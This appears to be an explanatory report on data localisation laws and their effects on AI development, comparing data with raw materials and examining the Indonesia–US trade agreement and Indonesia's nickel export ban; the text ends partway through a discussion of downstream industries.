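# Data localisation and the safe and equitable development of AI

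## What do data localisation rules require, and where do they touch AI?

A data localisation law requires holders of certain data to store or process them inside the country, whether or not copies may also be sent abroad. A bank in Mumbai, for example, must keep records of its customers' domestic payments on Indian servers. Such laws are older than the web (Singapore's rule on company records dates from 1967), but about half of those in force in early 2023 were adopted after 2015. They matter for AI because models learn from data, need data to answer requests and produce records when they run.

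Data localisation can be confused with data residency and data sovereignty. Data residency is the physical location of data, whether a law, a contract or a customer's preference determines it. A German hospital that pays a cloud company extra for servers in Frankfurt has chosen where its data are stored without a localisation law requiring it to. Data sovereignty is a state's claim to govern the data generated on its territory, and localisation is one way to enforce that claim.

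The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and the World Trade Organization sort governments' reasons for these laws into five groups in *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025). Privacy is the most familiar. The second is access to records for regulators, auditors and police, since a warrant is easier to enforce against a server at home. The third is national security, which can mean letting a country's own agencies read the data or keeping foreign agencies out. The fourth is cybersecurity, because some governments think domestic storage protects better against attack. The fifth is industrial policy, since keeping data in the country might help domestic firms. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), a paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, lists competition in AI among the public interests that data rules serve. Del Giovane,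 Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez note in *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (2023) that a government may cite cybersecurity when it mainly wants to protect local industry.

### From a copy at home to a ban on transfer

How strict a data localisation rule is depends on what must be done with the data inside the country and whether the data may also go abroad. The loosest kind requires only a local copy. For example, the United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 lets a company keep its accounting records anywhere abroad as long as a copy stays in the UK.

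India's rule on payment data is stricter because the data must be stored only in India. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, issued it as *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) and gave payment firms until October of that year to comply. It covers customers' names and account details, passwords and the full record of each transaction. Firms may still process payments abroad, but according to the RBI's answers to their questions, they must delete the data there and bring them back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. Cross-border payments are an exception, since a copy of the Indian part may also stay abroad.

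Stricter laws require data to be processed, as well as stored, in the country. Indonesia's Government Regulation 71 of 2019 requires public-sector operators to manage, process and store data in Indonesia. They may do this elsewhere if the storage technology they need is not available in the country, based on criteria set by a government authority. The regulation was still in force in April 2025, when the OECD listed South-East Asia's localisation laws in *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation*.

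Conditional transfer rules let data leave a country if stated safeguards are met. The best-known example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It allows personal data to go to a country whose protection the European Commission has found adequate. For other destinations, a firm can sign standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved, or a corporate group can adopt binding internal rules that a regulator has cleared. The GDPR is looser than the British accounting rule because it does not require data to be kept on a server in Europe, but it is stricter about where data can go.

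There is disagreement over whether rules that allow data to be transferred abroad only on certain conditions count as localisation. Some scholars include any restriction that in practice pushes firms to keep data in the country. The OECD paper *Data localisation trends and challenges* argues that the conditions usual in privacy laws do not necessarily amount to localisation. This narrower definition has the advantage that one can check it against the text of a law, though a condition that no firm can meet has the same effect as a ban.

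China requires some data to be stored in the country and requires official permission to export it. Its Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017 (amended in 2025), and the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law followed in 2021. Operators of "critical information infrastructure" must store in China the personal information and "important data" they collect there. They must pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. Under the procedure that began in September 2022, as Del Giovane and colleagues describe it, the firm first assesses the risks itself and applies through the provincial regulator. The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, then decides within 45 days, weighing national security, the sensitivity of the data and the level of protection at the destination. "Important data" covers anything that could endanger national security, the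 economy, social stability or public health, so a firm may not know in advance whether it holds any. The regulator relaxed the thresholds for personal data in 2024. China has since added a certification route for exporting personal information, according to Data Stewards' *Recent developments in data access policy March 2026* (2026).

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, by contrast, lets firms send personal data anywhere except to countries that the government names, as the law firm ELP explains in *Cross border data transfers under the DPDP Act* (2025). But the rules under the act also contain the strictest kind of provision, a bar on transfer, for "significant data fiduciaries", the data handlers that the government singles out for extra duties. These firms must ensure that any personal data the government specifies, and the traffic data about their movement, do not leave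 India, according to *DPDP Rules, 2025*, a commentary by the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in. These provisions are not yet binding. *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the main rules take full effect on 13 May 2027.

One country can thus have several kinds of rule at once. Tampi (2026), in *Data localisation is not a binary question*, advises Indian firms outside finance that no blanket localisation rule applies to them, but that they must work out which data sets they have to store in India, back up there or make accessible from there.

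Rules can also require access to data instead of local storage. From 2006 to 2015 Denmark required firms to keep their accounts in the country unless they met conditions for storing them abroad. It then let firms store the accounts anywhere, provided the Danish authorities could access them.

Localisation also differs from restrictions on exporting data to named rivals. The United States, for instance, restricts sales of some sensitive data to China and a few other states. A firm under such a restriction can still store its data in Dublin or Tokyo, because the restriction concerns who gets the data. India's power to blacklist destinations is closer to this kind of restriction than to the RBI's storage rule.

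### How common the rules are

In the OECD's newest worldwide count, now almost four years old, Del Giovane and colleagues found 96 data localisation measures in force in 40 countries in early 2023, and four more in draft. They counted only explicit legal requirements to store or process data within a country's territory, so the count excludes the GDPR's conditions on transfers. More than two-thirds of the measures required local storage and either banned transfers abroad or allowed them only with case-by-case permission. Such measures made up 91% of the total in non-OECD countries and 35% in OECD countries, where most measures required only local storage.

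No newer global tally seems to have replaced this one. The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, was still using the figure in its *DCO Policy Intelligence Report* (2026). In a later count for South-East Asia, from April 2025, the OECD found 14 legal instruments, two of them drafts. The number in force there had risen from two in 2012 to 12 in 2023, and ten of the 12 were of the strictest type. Indonesia had five. The OECD's *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data* counts 124 measures, but that total is not comparable because it includes open-data initiatives and other policies that do not require data to stay in the country.

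These totals are a poor guide to how much data the measures keep in the country, because Singapore's 1967 rule on company records and China's Cybersecurity Law each count as one. Classifying the measures also takes judgement. Del Giovane and colleagues put the Chinese law in the strictest class partly because its terms are so broad and ambiguous. Graham Greenleaf, a privacy scholar at Macquarie Law School, argues in *OECD on reports on ASEAN data flows* that the OECD has a clear policy preference against localisation. That is a reason to read the OECD's advice warily, but it matters less for the count, which rests on a test that anyone can apply to the legal texts.

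Governments have also agreed to limit their use of such rules. By 2022, 27 trade agreements involving 32 countries contained provisions against localisation, though the exceptions varied. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids its members from making the use of local computing facilities a condition of doing business.

About a third of the measures in the global count apply to the whole economy. The rest apply to particular sectors, most often finance (16%), the public sector (14%) and telecommunications (11%), followed by cloud computing, health, gambling and online platforms. Only 14% target personal data as such. For AI, the sectors covered matter more than the total number of measures, because the rules affect a developer only when it wants a kind of data they cover.

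### Where data enter an AI system

**Collection.** The developer of a large language model first gathers training data, the material from which the model learns. Most of the text comes from the public web, which localisation rules rarely reach because they bind organisations that hold data sets, usually of health, financial, government or user records. Viet Nam comes closest to an exception, since the OECD's list includes a 2024 decree that covers information on websites and social networks. But a duty to keep data on a server in Viet Nam does not stop a program abroad from copying a public page. Web pages also contain personal data, so the GDPR, a privacy law, can apply to copying them wherever the servers are.

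Training an AI model requires bringing data to a large cluster of chips, which may be in another country. A developer with permission to train a fraud-detection model on Indian payment records would have to do so in India. The RBI allows the records to be processed abroad only for payments and requires their deletion there within a day, while a large training run can last for weeks. If India required only that a copy be kept at home, the developer could send the records to a cluster in Texas. Under a rule like Indonesia's, which requires processing at home, a ministry's records can train a model only if suitable chips are available in the country. The GDPR would let a developer send European records to a cluster abroad under one of its safeguards, provided the developer also had a lawful basis for using them.

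**Fine-tuning**, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data, is the stage most exposed to localisation. A bank fine-tunes on its customers' complaints, a hospital on its clinical notes, and a tax office on its case files. The records that make a general model useful to these institutions are the ones that legislators most often want to keep in the country. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its learned parameters, the hospital can fine-tune it on its own machines and no record crosses a border. If the model runs only on its developer's servers abroad, the hospital has to upload the notes, which is a cross-border transfer.

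Whether data must stay in a country can depend on whether it identifies people. The law on Australia's national electronic health records requires the records to stay in Australia, but lets the system's operator process information abroad if it contains nothing personal or identifying.

Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, and each request can send data abroad. When a patient in Lyon describes her symptoms to a chatbot that runs in Virginia, personal data leave the European Union, and the provider needs a GDPR safeguard for them. If a rule covers only storage, the provider may be able to comply by deleting the request once it has replied. A rule on processing is much more demanding, because the model has to run inside the country. These laws apply to businesses that use AI tools as well as to the firms that build them. India Briefing's *How Do India's IT Act and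 DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (2026), for example, treats India's data protection act as part of the compliance framework for any company using AI.

**Logs and incident records.** Providers log requests, answers and errors to bill customers, fix faults and spot misuse, and they write reports when something goes wrong. Logs resemble the business records and telecommunications data that many localisation laws already cover, and India's coming rule on traffic data may apply to some of them. China's 2022 measures treat access from abroad as an export, so an engineer in Singapore who opens a covered log in Shanghai has made an outbound transfer, even though the file stays on a server in China. India's central bank, the RBI, lets firms share payment data with an overseas regulator only with its approval, so a firm would need that approval before showing a supervisor in London an incident record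 containing Indian payment details.

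## Why are data compared with raw materials, and who wants them kept at home?

The comparison starts from the trade in ores. A country that exports raw nickel earns the price of the ore, while the countries that turn it into steel or battery materials earn the value added by processing. Some governments have therefore banned exports of the unprocessed material, hoping that foreign buyers will build smelters near the mines. Indonesia, the world's largest nickel producer, calls its policy of processing minerals at home "downstreaming".

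Supporters of data localisation as industrial policy apply the same reasoning to data. People in a poor country produce data whenever they use a foreign app. The app's owner collects the data, trains a model on them abroad and sells the model's services back to the same people. Supporters argue that if the data had to stay in the country, some of the servers, engineers and profits would have to be there too.

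### The case for keeping data at home

The best-known version of the complaint comes from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, which warned in 2019 that developing countries could become "mere providers of raw data" and then have to pay for the "digital intelligence" made from those data, according to eTrade for all's *Global efforts needed to spread digital economy benefits, UN report says*. Digital intelligence means the insights and predictions that firms get by processing data, and an AI model is now the clearest example. UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report 2021* repeats the warning. Shamika Sirimanne, then UNCTAD's director of technology and logistics, said that unequal gains from data were adding to the older gap in access to digital technology.

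The complaint is persuasive partly because so few firms collect the data. Around 2019 the United States and China had more than 75% of the world market for cloud computing and 90% of the market value of the 70 largest platforms, according to a commentary from APC, the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil-society groups. A country cannot easily play one platform off against another in such a market. The World Bank (2026) accepts this part of the case in *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of its *World Development Report 2026*, finding that global AI companies get more value from user data than the users do, because more users bring more data, which improve the product and so attract still more users.

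Some writers call this "data colonialism". Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who made the term widely known, compare collecting data about people's lives with the colonial seizure of land and minerals. Their objection applies to domestic firms as well as foreign ones, so it does not by itself justify a localisation law. UNCTAD's objection does not either, because the remedy it suggested in 2019 was to reorganise the whole digital economy and divide the gains more fairly.

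*The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) describes how policymakers in several countries claim authority over data on the same basis as they do over natural resources. India has called data a "sovereign asset" and said its control of them is non-negotiable. In June 2019 its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, told a G20 meeting that free trade could not justify the free flow of data. The same month another minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, said India would let data move only if other countries reciprocated. This position is as much about bargaining as about industry, because it treats access to Indian data as something to exchange.

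Rich countries make the argument too. Thierry Breton, then the European Union's internal market commissioner, said in 2020 that European companies should have priority in using European data, so that the value would be created in Europe. Europe's share of the platform economy was tiny by the figures above, so in this respect it is in the same position as India or Indonesia.

### The case against

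The United States government holds the opposite view and has told its diplomats to argue for it abroad. Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the cable instructing them to do so, dated 18 February 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). In it the State Department argued that data sovereignty and localisation laws disrupt global data flows, raise costs and cybersecurity risks, and "limit Artificial Intelligence (AI) and cloud services". It also argued that such laws expand government control in ways that can enable censorship.

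The department asked diplomats to track proposals for restricting data flows and gave them talking points in favour of an alternative, the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum. The United States, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and others founded the forum in 2022 to combine free data flows with privacy protection. In the cable, the department also accused China of offering attractive infrastructure projects together with restrictive data policies, and so gaining access to other countries' data for surveillance.

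The department objected to localisation in the strict sense and also to the GDPR's conditions on sending personal data abroad. Bert Hubert, a cloud specialist from the Netherlands who used to sit on the body overseeing that country's spy agencies, told Reuters that Washington was demanding that Europeans disregard their own privacy rules where these hinder American business.

Susan Aaronson, a trade scholar at George Washington University, also opposes localisation, but she does not defend American policy. She uses "AI nationalism" for policies that favour a country's own AI firms over foreign ones, and her main example is the American effort to deny China advanced chips, personal data and capital. She argues that developers combine their own data with licensed and web-scraped material from many countries because a larger and more representative data set generally gives a more accurate model.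 Each national restriction makes such a set harder to assemble.

She also argues that localisation can hurt the local firms it might be expected to help. Complying with the rules is expensive, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft can spread the cost over far more customers than a small cloud company can. The supply of cloud services in the country may therefore shrink, leaving the largest foreign firms in a stronger position. Some American firms already encourage governments' wish for "sovereign AI" and profit from it.

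Aaronson and UNCTAD describe much the same payments from poor countries to rich ones. Aaronson says developing countries are in a "Catch-22" because they need AI to keep their exports competitive but must pay rent for it to the countries that dominate and subsidise the technology. Her remedy, however, is more data sharing. She wants governments to negotiate common rules on data, for example at the World Trade Organization, and points to schemes in Colombia, Japan and South Korea that encourage organisations to share data, including Japan's, which has been opened to foreign companies. She thinks a government that calls data sovereign is saying that the benefits should stop at its border, which wastes much of what others could do with the data.

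### The World Bank's middle position

The World Bank agrees with supporters of localisation that dependence on a few AI powers is a problem, but it doubts that holding back raw inputs will solve it. Developing countries have data and several of the minerals used in AI hardware, both of which those powers want. The Bank finds that mining rarely gives a country bargaining power unless it can also process the minerals, and most cannot.

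In many developing countries, data are scattered across informal systems and government agencies, and divided among dozens or hundreds of language communities, each of which may be too small to justify a specialised model. The Bank's point matters for localisation because a law can keep these records in the country but does not ensure that anyone combines them.

The Bank treats localisation as one of several measures for "AI sovereignty", along with subsidised computing, local models and domestic chip-making. It accepts that such measures are rational for a government that mainly wants to be less dependent, and that they may help a country move into more valuable parts of the AI industry. But it expects that they will often fail to achieve even these aims. If a foreign company runs the local data centre, that company's home government may still be able to demand the data, for instance in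 a serious criminal investigation. The centre will probably also depend on imported hardware and software.

Data centres can also become politically unpopular. Residents of Johor, the Malaysian state with South-East Asia's fastest-growing cluster of data centres, have turned against the expansion. A private developer that meets such opposition can build in another country, but a government that has promised a national data centre cannot. The Bank's last objection is that when many countries build duplicate systems, each loses the savings that come from a large shared market, and AI becomes more expensive for the next country that tries. Small countries suffer most, while the leading foreign firms go on selling into the divided markets.

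The Bank recommends a middle path, which would leave some dependence in place. Countries would buy from several suppliers, use open-weight models, govern their data well, help to write technical standards and bargain in coalitions. The Bank also warns that a country that depends heavily on another for trade may adjust its technology choices even without a threat. Indonesia did face a threat, and it made concessions on both minerals and data.

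### The Indonesia–United States agreement

In 2025 the United States threatened to put a 32% tariff on Indonesian goods. The two governments announced the outline of a deal on 22 July and signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Washington on 19 February 2026, a day after the date of Rubio's cable. According to *US Indonesia Trade Deal*, a review by the law firm DFDL, Indonesia agreed to remove tariffs on more than 99% of American products. The United States kept a 19% tariff on most Indonesian goods but exempted 1,819 product lines, including palm oil and coffee.

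The main text of the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) is vague about data. It requires Indonesia to ensure that data can move electronically "across trusted borders with appropriate protection for the conduct of business". The specific commitments are in Annex III, which is equally part of the agreement. In that annex, Indonesia promises to give certainty that personal data can move to the United States, by recognising the US as a country that protects data adequately under Indonesian law.

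Indonesia's 2022 data protection law lets a firm send personal data to a country whose protection is at least equal to Indonesia's, as ABNR's *The Data Deal* explains. Otherwise the firm needs binding safeguards or, failing those, the person's consent. That recognition would place the United States among those countries, so American companies could move Indonesians' personal data without additional safeguards, according to ERIA's *Rethinking Indonesia-US Cross-Border Personal Data Transfer*, a brief from a research institute on East Asian economies. ERIA adds that Indonesia's own system of data protection is still incomplete. The European Union assesses another country's protections before finding them adequate, whereas Indonesia would be making the finding because it had promised to in a trade deal.

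Two less noticed clauses in Annex III deal with localisation itself. Indonesia must not impose requirements to process data onshore, "particularly in the financial space", as long as its authorities have immediate, complete and continuing access to data held abroad. It must also refrain from "adopting or maintaining" rules that restrict where American insurers process or store data. The second clause clearly covers existing rules. The first clause's effect on them is less certain, because it is in an article on payment networks and refers only to imposing requirements. Both would move Indonesia towards the position Denmark took on company accounts in 2015, when it dropped its local storage requirement in return for guaranteed access.

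Other clauses limit the policies Indonesia could use to turn data into local industry. Outside government procurement, it may not require American firms to hand over technology or source code, or to favour a particular technology, as a condition of doing business. It must also exempt American companies and goods from local content requirements.

Indonesian officials describe the data commitment more narrowly. According to Asia Times, the Coordinating Ministry for Economic Affairs said it covered commercial data, such as transactions and market research, but not sensitive personal or strategic data. *Indonesia and United States Agree on Reciprocal Trade Agreement*, from the president's advisory council (Wantimpres), describes "limited cross-border data transfers" under national law. But the clause in Annex III is about personal data and contains no such limit. The ministry's distinction is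 also hard to apply, because a record of what someone bought is both commercial and personal.

Annex III requires Indonesia to lift its limits on selling industrial commodities, expressly including critical minerals, to American buyers. Indonesia must cooperate with American companies in mining, processing and downstream production, and drop ownership limits for American investors in mining. It must also cap the output of foreign-owned smelters at the level of its mining quotas, which would heavily affect Chinese companies.

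The two governments read the export clause differently. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the deal, Indonesia will lift export restrictions on "all industrial commodities, including critical minerals". A day after the signing, Indonesian officials said that raw ore exports would remain banned, according to Petromindo's *Indonesia rules out raw mineral exports as US seeks smelter curbs* (2026). Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, said that the clause lifted restrictions only on minerals that had been through secondary processing. Dwi Anggia, the energy ministry's spokesperson, said that the clause was mainly meant to encourage investment and left the downstreaming policy unchanged.

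This disagreement was already visible in 2025. Two days after the outline was announced, The Jakarta Post's *RI insists on mineral export curbs amid US tariff deal* (2025) quoted the energy ministry as saying that mineral exports would stay under Indonesian regulations. A letter that month from the Office of Senator Cortez Masto (2025) in Washington cited Indonesian statements that no directive or policy change allowed such exports to the United States.

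The article on critical minerals neither defines "industrial commodities" nor mentions ore, so Indonesia can stress the word "industrial" and the United States the words "critical minerals". The agreement does not provide for binding arbitration. A government that thinks the other has broken it can act under its own law, and either can withdraw on 30 days' notice. The meaning of the clause would therefore depend on bargaining, in which the United States can use its tariff to apply strong pressure. DFDL concludes that Indonesia is giving up some of the leverage that its ore ban was meant to protect, and that the agreement also limits its future use of data localisation.

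**Objections in Indonesia.** Critics of the data clause have mostly based their objections on rights. Anis Hidayah, chair of the national human rights commission, said in August 2025 that protecting personal data is a human right that the government must respect (Saputra, 2025, *Komnas HAM highlights importance of protecting Indonesians' personal data*). After the signing, Rahman and Utomo (2026) argued in *Data protection at stake in the Indonesia-US trade agreement* that the deal treats personal data as a commodity, although Indonesian law protects them as a constitutional right. They noted that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and listed mass surveillance and economic exploitation among the risks that critics see.

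This objection does not fit well with the comparison to ore, because someone who wants data processed at home for profit also treats them as a commodity, and disagrees with Washington only about who should get the profit. Economic nationalists come closer to the ore argument. The Center of Reform on Economics, an Indonesian research group, called the agreement a new form of economic exploitation. Kusman and Moeljadi (2026), in *Indonesia's sovereignty at risk*, contrast it with the 1964 doctrine of Sukarno, the first president, which demanded economic self-reliance as well as political sovereignty.

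The agreement's clauses on data and minerals do not yet appear to bind anyone. The agreement takes effect 90 days after the two governments notify each other that their domestic procedures are complete, unless they choose another date. According to DFDL, Indonesia had not done so by the middle of 2026, and its House of Representatives wanted a thorough review first. In October, Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called the agreement "proposed". On 1 December the trade ministry was still preparing to implement it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Trade Minister Budi Santoso Meets with US Government Delegation for Trade Discussions* (2026).

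Indonesia's reasons for accepting them have also changed. The day after the signing, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the 32% threat did not authorise tariffs. Washington has since used other laws to impose them. In July 2026 it put a 10% duty on Indonesian goods in a case about forced labour. The rate would have been 12.5% if Indonesia had not promised in the agreement to ban imports made with forced labour. In late November Indonesia's foreign ministry was responding to a proposed US tariff of 18% (Ariesta, 2026, *Indonesia Cermati Usulan Tarif Baru AS, Kemlu*).

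### Which parts of the dispute evidence can settle

Some of the disagreement is about values. Trade statistics cannot show whether Indonesians' personal data should be subject to American law, and a government may knowingly accept higher costs to depend less on foreign firms. But each position also rests on claims about what happens when a country keeps its data at home.

Those who make the industrial case for localisation assume that export bans on ore brought industry to the countries that tried them, and that those countries kept a good share of the value. Indonesia's processed nickel exports rose sharply, though economists dispute how much of the gain stayed in the country. Those making the case also assume that data are similar enough to ore for the same policy to work. That depends on whether an AI developer that cannot take Indonesian records abroad would build in Indonesia or use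 other data instead.

The State Department and Aaronson rely on claims about cost, so it matters how much localisation raises the price of cloud services and whether local firms pay more of the increase than large foreign firms do. Researchers could test the World Bank's doubts by checking whether countries that have had such laws for years gained computing power, skilled people and models they would otherwise have lacked. It is also unclear whether the rules keep enough data out of training to make models worse, and for whom. Speakers of languages with little text on the public web could be the most affected, since a model may learn those languages mainly from records that a localisation law covers. The laws could also stop a safety tester in one country from examining the records of a failure in another.

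## Did bans on exporting raw materials build local industries?

In some cases they did. Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore brought dozens of smelters to the country and made it the world's largest producer of refined nickel. Its ban on exporting bauxite, the ore of aluminium, began at the same time but closed mines and brought few smelters. Fifty-three countries banned exports of some mineral between 2009 and 2023, according to *How Indonesia's ban on raw nickel exports provides lessons*, a policy paper from the London School of Economics (Utamawati and Yusuf, 2026). Several of them were following Indonesia's example with nickel, according to *Indonesia's nickel refining boom*, a commentary from IIED, a London research institute.

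### How a ban changes prices

Suppose the metal in one unit of ore sells for 130 on the world market. Foreign smelters can process the ore for 30, and competition among them raises the ore price to 100. A smelter in the mining country would spend 45 on the same work, perhaps because its workers are new to the trade and its electricity is expensive. It can pay at most 85 for the ore without making a loss, so miners sell abroad and nobody builds a smelter at home.

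The government then bans ore exports. Miners can sell only to home smelters, and if there are few smelters, they need not bid the price up to 85. Suppose the price falls to 60. The smelter earns 25 on each unit (130 minus 45 minus 60), and the miner receives 40 less than before. The country as a whole loses 15, the extra cost of processing at home. The new ore price changes what the miner and the smelter each receive, but not the total loss. At a price of 85, for example, the miner would lose 15 and the smelter would earn nothing.

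The price could fall as far as 60 if a single smelting company were the only buyer of ore. Kee and Xie (2025) model this extreme case in *Nickel, Steel and Cars*, a World Bank working paper. The company holds back its purchases, because buying more would raise the price of every unit it buys. If miners increase their output by ε% when the price rises by 1%, the company pays a fraction ε/(1+ε) of what another unit of ore is worth to it. In the example the ore is worth 85 to the smelter, so with ε at 2.4 it would pay 60. It would pay less if miners could respond less to the price.

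The ban thus works like a subsidy to smelters, except that miners pay it and it does not appear in the government's budget. This makes bans attractive to governments that are short of money. Kee and Xie cite evidence that rich countries mainly use subsidies for industrial policy, while developing countries mostly restrict trade.

Export earnings can rise even when the country loses overall. The country used to export ore worth 100 and now exports metal worth 130, so its export earnings have risen by 30% even though it is 15 worse off. The loss is larger if the low ore price closes mines. A mine that spends 70 to dig up a unit of ore made a profit of 30 before the ban and has to shut when ore sells for 60. The country loses that 30 and gets no metal, because the ore is no longer mined.

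Learning can turn the loss into a gain. If experience, better equipment and nearby suppliers cut the home smelter's costs from 45 to 25, the country earns 105 per unit, which is 5 more than it earned from exporting ore. But it must first make up its earlier losses. If costs stayed at 45 for ten years and then dropped to 25, that would take another thirty years, and longer if one counts interest.

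A large share of the world market can also reverse the result. If the ban makes the metal scarce and its price rises from 130 to 150, the country again earns 105. The higher price lasts only while buyers can neither find ore elsewhere nor do without the metal, and it falls if the new smelters produce enough metal to end the scarcity.

Workers may gain too, but the example leaves this out because it treats wages purely as a cost. If 20 of the smelter's 45 goes to people who would otherwise earn 5 on a farm, they are 15 better off, which cancels the country's loss.

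Foreign ownership changes the result more than any of these. If a foreign company owns the smelter, the profit of 25 goes abroad, and the country keeps the 60 that miners receive, plus any tax and any gain to workers. A 20% tax on profits would bring in 5, but a tax holiday would reduce that to zero. The country would then benefit from lower smelting costs or a higher metal price only if the smelter paid more for ore or labour.

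| Case | Miner receives | Smelter earns | Country earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners export the ore | 100 | – | 100 |
| Ban | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| Ban, and the smelter's costs fall from 45 to 25 | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Ban, and the metal price rises from 130 to 150 | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Ban, with a foreign smelter that pays no tax | 60 | 25, which goes abroad | 60 |

### Indonesia's nickel smelters

A 2009 law gave Indonesian mining companies five years to start processing their ore at home. According to an early draft of *The (Un)intended Consequences of Export Restrictions* by Bosker, van den Herik and colleagues, investors doubted that the government would give up its export revenue, so they built almost no processing capacity. When the ban took effect in January 2014, many mines had no buyers and closed. Nickel ore output fell by 76% in the first year. Indonesia's share of world nickel production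 fell from 32% in 2013 to about 8% in 2015.

The government relaxed the ban in January 2017, when it faced a budget deficit and the country still had too few smelters. It allowed companies to export low-grade ore, containing less than 1.7% nickel, if they committed to building smelters within five years. By September 2019 it counted 11 working smelters and 25 under development, and it announced a full ban from 1 January 2020, two years earlier than planned.

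The industry then grew from two nickel smelters in operation in 2014 to 59 in 2025, according to Utamawati and Yusuf. Output of ferronickel, an alloy of nickel and iron used to make stainless steel, rose from 90,000 tonnes in 2013 to 2.38 million tonnes in 2021. In 2024 Indonesia mined 2.2 million of the world's 3.7 million tonnes of nickel.

Estimates of the growth in exports vary with the products they cover. Utamawati and Yusuf find that annual exports of ferronickel and similar alloys never exceeded about $1 billion before the ban and reached about $15 billion in 2023. *Indonesia's Nickel Boom* (2026), a case study from SOAS University of London, also covers the intermediate materials for batteries, and puts processed nickel exports at $5.8 billion in 2020 and $22 billion in 2023. Joko Widodo, the president who imposed the ban, claimed a rise from $2.1 billion to $30 billion, according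 to Emerging Europe's *Rough trade*. All three sets of figures are for gross exports, which can grow while a country loses money, as they did in the example when they rose from 100 to 130. Part of the growth also came from higher prices, since nickel reached a record price in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine and has since fallen by about half.

Other conditions also favoured smelting in Indonesia. The country's ore is rich in nickel and lies near the surface. China's steel industry needed it, and China's government was encouraging its companies to invest abroad. Indonesia added tax holidays of five to 20 years, exemptions from import duties, energy subsidies and simpler permits. It is hard to say how many smelters these would have attracted without a ban. Still, almost none appeared in the five years between the ban's announcement and its start, and Chinese companies invested billions once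 they could no longer buy the ore. The ban probably determined when and where companies built the smelters, though smelting nickel in Indonesia already made sense.

### Who gained

Chinese companies own about three-quarters of Indonesia's nickel refining capacity. Two of them, Tsingshan and Jiangsu Delong, together account for more than 70%, according to SOAS. Indonesians have a stake, including about half of the 90,000-worker industrial park at Morowali on the island of Sulawesi, but Chinese companies have majority control almost everywhere. Indonesia is so closer to the last row of the table than to the second, particularly because most of the foreign smelters have tax holidays of up to 20 years.

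The ore price also moved as in the example. Utamawati and Yusuf describe an oligopsony, a market with only a few buyers, in which groups of Chinese and Indonesian smelting companies can dictate the price of ore and reduce mining companies' profits. Some of the money that used to go to mining companies now goes to the smelters' owners, who include Indonesian business families. According to SOAS, more than half of the country's 50 richest billionaires have investments linked to nickel.

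SOAS reports that tax revenue from processing nickel has risen tenfold since the ban. This is a gain, but without the ban miners would have earned more and paid more in taxes and royalties. The rise also does not show how much the treasury will collect once the current smelters are old and their tax holidays have ended.

The economies of the provinces with the smelters have grown much faster than Indonesia's as a whole. Between 2010 and 2025, Central Sulawesi's economy grew by 345% and North Maluku's by 399%, compared with 98% nationally. Mining and manufacturing rose from 15% to 58% of Central Sulawesi's economy. But these figures measure gross domestic product, which includes the profits of foreign-owned smelters, so local people's incomes may have grown much less. The two provinces together produce only about 2% of Indonesia's output, so the boom could not have changed the national economy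 much by itself.

**Jobs.** Bosker and colleagues measured how employment changed after the 2014 ban in Indonesian districts with nickel or bauxite licences, relative to districts with neither mineral. Of the country's 497 districts, fifteen had nickel licences and nine had bauxite licences. The employment data came from a labour force survey of more than 500,000 people a year. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between districts and for events that affected the whole country in a given year.

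In the 2025 version of their study, Bosker and colleagues find that employment in nickel districts dipped at first, then rose as the smelters opened. A typical district gained thousands of jobs, according to *New research reveals when export bans backfire*, a summary from the lead author's university, Erasmus School of Economics. The effect of each additional smelter is less clear. The early draft linked each one to about 5% more employment in its district. Another version of *The (Un)intended Consequences of Export Restrictions* found that a fall in farm work entirely offset the mining and manufacturing jobs a new plant added. In that version, total employment also rose in nickel districts that never got a smelter. The draft suggests this may be because the national government shares mining revenue with mining districts, which can then hire more public workers.

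These results are the best evidence that people near the mines benefited, although they come from only fifteen districts. They do not show that Indonesia as a whole gained, because some workers moved in from other districts and the comparison does not count profits that went abroad. Even so, farm workers gained by moving into better-paid smelter jobs, and the worked example leaves out gains of this kind.

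Researchers disagree about how much Indonesians have learned. In a memo, Camba (2024) credits the ban with hundreds of thousands of jobs and says that Chinese workers have passed on higher-value skills to Indonesians. SOAS counts only tens of thousands of jobs in smelting and processing. It agrees that some skills have developed, but argues that Indonesia attached too few conditions to the investments to secure real transfers of technology. Learning could eventually make the ban worthwhile, but so far the Chinese companies hold most of the knowledge.

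### From smelters to cars and batteries

Indonesia also wanted industries that use the metal. Kee and Xie studied industries that use iron and steel, such as those making cars, car parts, pipes, machinery and furniture. They measured the domestic value-added ratio, meaning the share of an export's value created inside the exporting country. If a company exports a car part for $100 that contains $40 of imported steel and nothing else from abroad, the ratio is 60%.

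In their model, the ban makes ore cheaper, which makes Indonesian steel cheaper, and manufacturers then replace some imported steel with Indonesian steel. This raises the ratio. But cheap steel also allows weaker firms to survive, and these firms use workers and materials that more productive firms could have used.

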